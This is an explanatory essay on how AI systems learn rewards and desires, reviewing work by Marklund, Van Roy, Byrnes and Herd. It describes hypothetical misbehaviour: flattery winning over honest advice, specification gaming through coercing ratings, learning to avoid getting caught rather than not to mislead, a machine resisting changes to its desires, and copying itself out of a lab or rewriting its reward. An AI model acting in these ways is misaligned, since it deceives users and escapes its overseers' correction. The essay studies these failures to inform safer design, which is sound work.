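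*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a more dangerous mistake, in which a program treats value as reward. In its example, an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

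Their mathematical example has three situations, which might come from the life of a man who loves a certain singer. An ordinary day is worth 0 to him, and there is a 1 in 98 chance that tickets will go on sale the next day. When they do, he spends that day in a queue, which he dislikes (−1), and the next day at the concert (100). Ordinary life then resumes. A full round lasts 100 days on average and brings him a total of 99, or 0.99 a day.

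A day in the queue has a high value because a concert follows. Compared with an ordinary day, it is worth −1 + 100 − 2·0.99 ≈ 97, where the last term removes what he would get in two average days anyway. Suppose an assistant learns his rewards from his choices, and that what it learns is 94% reward and 6% value:

learned reward for queueing = 0.94·(−1) + 0.06·97 ≈ 4.9.

If the assistant lets him go to the concert, its expected learned reward is about (4.9 + 100) ÷ 100 ≈ 1.05 a day, because so many ordinary days follow. If it keeps him in the queue, its expected learned reward is 4.9 a day. So it keeps him there indefinitely, at a true reward of −1 a day, the worst possible result. With these numbers, a mixture with a little over 2% value is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any share of value, however small, if the final reward is large enough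 and the wait for another chance is long enough.

Mistaking advantage for reward would not trap the man in the queue, because staying another day has an advantage of about −2. The two papers are therefore less opposed than they seem. The assistant has a reason to prolong the queue if being in it is scored as good, but not if each step is scored by whether it is the best one available.

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes the same failure in a 2017 experiment. A program learned a reward function for the video game Montezuma's Revenge from people's choices between clips. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but the trained agent climbed to the top and stayed there.

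One remedy is to assume that people score each clip by the reward within it plus the value of the situation it ends in, and to learn both quantities from their choices. Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate the two perfectly. They expect severe failures when what people most want is rare and an unpleasant means of getting it is easy to prolong, but they have proved this only for their three-situation example. Much ordinary help fits that description, such as help with a job search.

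### Updating desires too much or too little

Any practical reward function will have some flaws, even if it mostly measures the right thing. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that continued learning keeps fitting a machine's desires more closely to the reward function, including any parts that its designers got wrong.

Suppose the smoker's assistant has come to value honest advice at 0.8 and flattery at 0.2. The smoker's ratings, which supply its reward, average 0.6 for honest advice and 0.9 for flattery. With a learning rate of 0.5, its values change as follows:

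| Times it has tried each | Honest advice | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

After two trials, the assistant prefers flattery. Its designer could have prevented this by turning off the updates after one trial, but that would also have preserved every other mistake the assistant had made by then. If all its early customers wanted exactly what they asked for, it may have learned to value carrying out requests. It would then order the smoker's cigarettes, and nothing he said afterwards could change its values.

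Byrnes calls this a choice between over-sculpting and under-sculpting desires. Over-sculpting leads to specification gaming, in which a machine gets reward in ways its designers didn't intend. His example is a machine that forces people to give it good ratings by kidnapping their families. Under-sculpting leads to goal misgeneralisation, in which what a machine learned in training gives the wrong answer in a new situation. One reader objected that the terms suggest a happy medium, when a machine can have both faults at once. For example, the assistant might learn to flatter people before it learned the difference between what they ask for and what they want.

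Stopping early also assumes that the machine learns the right thing first. Byrnes doubts this about honesty. To avoid misleading people or to avoid getting caught, the machine must keep track of what people believe, but people get visibly annoyed only when they catch it misleading them. He expects the machine to learn to avoid getting caught before it learns not to mislead, which would leave no good moment to stop.

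Byrnes points out that a machine with enough foresight may also prevent updates itself, by avoiding experiences that would change its desires, as the man in the earlier example avoids heroin. This would protect good desires as well as bad ones, so the result would depend on what the machine wanted when it first understood that its desires could change. Its designers would find that hard to predict.

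People seem to manage by selectively pausing their learning. In Byrnes's 2025 account, people learn to recognise others' suffering when those others are physically present, and this learning pauses when they are absent, so it isn't undone. People can therefore feel bad about harming aliens they will never meet. In 2026 Byrnes withdrew part of this explanation. He now thinks the important thing is that compassion responds to what a person believes about others' happiness, and that pausing updates by itself leads to things like phobias.

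He finds both sides of the dilemma unacceptable, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes him going back and forth between them. He now leans towards letting desires keep updating, because people already live this way, and relies on the machine's foresight to protect the values that matter to it. That helps only if those values are good by the time the machine can protect them.

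### Approval reward

If learning pushes desires towards whatever brings reward, people should be more ruthless than they are. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (December 2025), Byrnes explains why they aren't by proposing an innate drive he calls approval reward. When a person interacts with a friend who is paying attention to her, the friend's good feelings reward her and the friend's bad feelings do the opposite. The drive then generalises, so just imagining what her friends would think also brings some reward. He thinks this happens thousands of times a day in most people and explains why they take pride in following norms when nobody is watching.

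In the earlier arithmetic, the woman saving for a house got a reward of −1 for each year of saving. But Byrnes would say that saving is probably already rewarding, because she is proud of it and perhaps tells her friends how it is going. He makes the same point about an eighteen-year-old who plans to be a doctor. She has never been a doctor, so something else must motivate her to take a chemistry class now. He thinks it is nearly always approval, real or imagined.

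Approval reward also affects which desires people want to have. A machine without it would normally want to keep its current goal, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill. People mostly want to have desires that would impress the people they admire, so they are often happy for their desires to change. They also hesitate to carry out a plan that would shock their friends, however good its results might be.

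A designer can't get the same effect by secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. Byrnes thinks the robot would learn to want people to notice when it does. Approval reward works differently because it responds to a person's thoughts, including how she thinks she would look to others. Byrnes expects an AI based on reinforcement learning to lack this drive unless programmers deliberately add it, and nobody yet knows how. Language models show some of the same behaviour because they imitate people, but he doesn't say whether more powerful models would still show it.

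The theory is speculative because the brain circuit behind it is a hypothesis. One reader thought Byrnes gave too much credit to social instincts, and that people behave well largely because they depend on others and usually get caught when they behave badly. Byrnes largely agreed, and said he cites human kindness to show that it is possible, without claiming that it is common. The concession still matters for a designer, because a very powerful AI might not depend on anyone or be much deterred by the risk of getting caught.

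### Pride in being right

Byrnes's 2026 essay considers how to put such drives into a machine. He would combine approval reward with sympathy reward, which makes other people's pleasure rewarding and their suffering unpleasant. Sympathy reward alone could lead a machine to strap everyone to tables with heroin drips. Approval reward should restrain the machine by making it proud of respecting people's wishes. He would leave out the counterparts of these drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

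He worries that the machine might care about the wrong things, such as the welfare of teddy bears. It might stop being honest once it was too powerful to be caught. Its desire for a blissful future might also weaken its respect for people's wishes, perhaps through a slow change in society's norms. He presents the last two worries as arguments between an imagined pessimist and optimist, and neither wins outright.

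He also considers a machine whose goal is to be a helpful assistant in whatever people are already doing, which is close to helping them get what they want. A machine that sought immediate approval would flatter people, and one that sought eventual approval would brainwash them. A machine that took pride in being helpful, as most people understand the word, would still tend to flatter them. It might tell the smoker that one packet won't hurt, because few people think it's helpful to keep disagreeing with someone.

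Byrnes therefore prefers what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would try to understand the dangers of advanced AI and tell people their options, leaving them to decide. To build one, he would make confusion innately unpleasant and understanding innately delightful. He thinks that in some people, including himself, this kind of enjoyment grows into admiration for others who share it, and then into pride in being honest and clear. He considers this more promising than having the machine seek a particular person's approval, which it could win by merely seeming honest.

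He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the alternatives seem worse. He hasn't worked out how enjoyment turns into pride, and he admits that someone who knew nothing about humans would never propose such a roundabout design. People might also ignore the machine's advice. The plan's goal doesn't depend on anyone's satisfaction, which is an advantage, but it replaces the original objective. A machine that loved the truth would tell the smoker about his lungs but might not care whether he stopped smoking.

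A reader suggested making AIs strongly risk-averse instead, so that they would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied that such an AI might also prefer flattering its makers for a certain payment to risking honest advice, which they could reject. The reader disagreed, and they did not resolve the question.

### Raising the value of a concept directly

Seth Herd's proposal in *Human preferences as RL critic values* would avoid much of this learning. It needs a machine whose critic governs its plans, that already understands a good deal about the world, and that is still under human control. The designers would prompt it to "think about helping humans get things they want". While it did so, they would press a button that strengthened the connections from all its active concepts to the critic. The idea of helping people would then have a very high learned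 value, and the machine would plan to help them.

Byrnes described a similar plan in 2023 that used the concept of human flourishing. Designers would look for the concept inside the machine instead of prompting it, then make sure the concept's value never faded and no other desire became as strong. The value would need this protection if ordinary learning continued. If the designers set the value of helping to 10 but helping brought a reward of only 1, a learning rate of 0.5 would reduce the value to 5.5 after one update and about 2.1 after three.

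If the edit worked, it would be a counterexample to strict grounding in machines. The goal would motivate the machine through learned value, as goals do in Byrnes's account of people, but no past reward would have produced that value. The case would resemble the one in which a surgeon gives the woman her desire for a house overnight.

Finding the right concept is harder than the button makes it sound. A machine that is thinking about helping people is also thinking about other things, such as the researchers who asked it to. Suppose the idea of helping is active at a level of 0.9 and the idea of answering researchers' questions at 0.6, and the edit multiplies these by 10 to give values of 9 and 6. The machine later considers two plans, and the critic adds up the value of each concept in proportion to how well the plan fits it:

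| Plan | Fit with helping | Fit with answering researchers | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the smoker through a difficult week | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Get researchers to question it about helping | 0.5 | 1 | 10.5 |

It chooses the interview. The edit also takes place while the machine is only thinking about helping someone, so the machine might come to value the thought. Herd believes a critic can learn to distinguish imagining something from making it happen, but it would have to relearn this after the edit unless the designers edited that distinction too.

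Even a better edit would leave some errors in the critic's estimates, and the planner would tend to find plans that exploit them, as Millidge expects with learned utility functions. Reward can correct the critic after an ordinary mistake, but Byrnes points out that this is too late if the machine has already sent a copy of itself out of the laboratory or rewritten the reward function.

The concept may also change. Herd lists shifts in values and in how the machine represents things among the problems his proposal doesn't solve, and Byrnes considers this the greatest danger of leaving desires alone. In his view, a concept is a loose bundle of associations that changes as the machine learns, and associations that agree in familiar cases conflict in new ones. He gives the example of persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up his faith, which might make the man happier and later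 grateful but isn't what he wants now.

A person who faced such a case would think it over and consult her own moral feelings, but a machine with an edited critic has no such feelings. Byrnes suggests that it might form a preference more or less at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or replace the old concept with new ones that it doesn't value. He adds that people easily overlook this problem because "human flourishing" partly means "good". When they ask whether something counts as flourishing, they consult their own values without noticing.

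One commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* thought that language models already reason well about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions they have picked up from human text and later training. Byrnes had argued that such cases are less unfamiliar than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. After reading the comment, he wrote that he might have been thinking about this part of the problem wrongly. He has become more pessimistic about editing desires since 2023, but his argument against it is about a kind of machine that doesn't exist yet. Neither he nor Herd reports an experiment.

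### Saying it in words

With a language model, the designer doesn't have to search for the concept. If she tells the model to help people get what they want, it can draw on what it has learned from human text about helping and wanting. It would probably infer that a man who has said he is quitting smoking may not want his cigarette order filled. But the model's disposition to act on the instruction came from imitation and reward, as the last section described, so this method inherits the problems of reward functions even though the designer never writes one.

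Byrnes thinks language models are basically fine as people use them today, mainly because they learned by imitating people. He expects reinforcement learning to have more influence on later models, which would make them less like people. If he is right, specifying a goal with the same sentence could become less reliable as models improve, even though they would understand the sentence better. Training a model on written principles gives their wording a more lasting effect, but graders still have to judge whether the model's answers fit the principles.

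Words also allow the machine to ask what its user means. Van Roy retells the story of King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold and loses his food and his daughter. The story could have ended well if the genie had been unsure what the king wanted and had asked him, "are you really sure? even food?" An assistant could ask the smoker a similar question before ordering. But asking delays the order and may annoy him, so if its graders reward finished orders and satisfied customers, the assistant may learn to send the cigarettes without asking.
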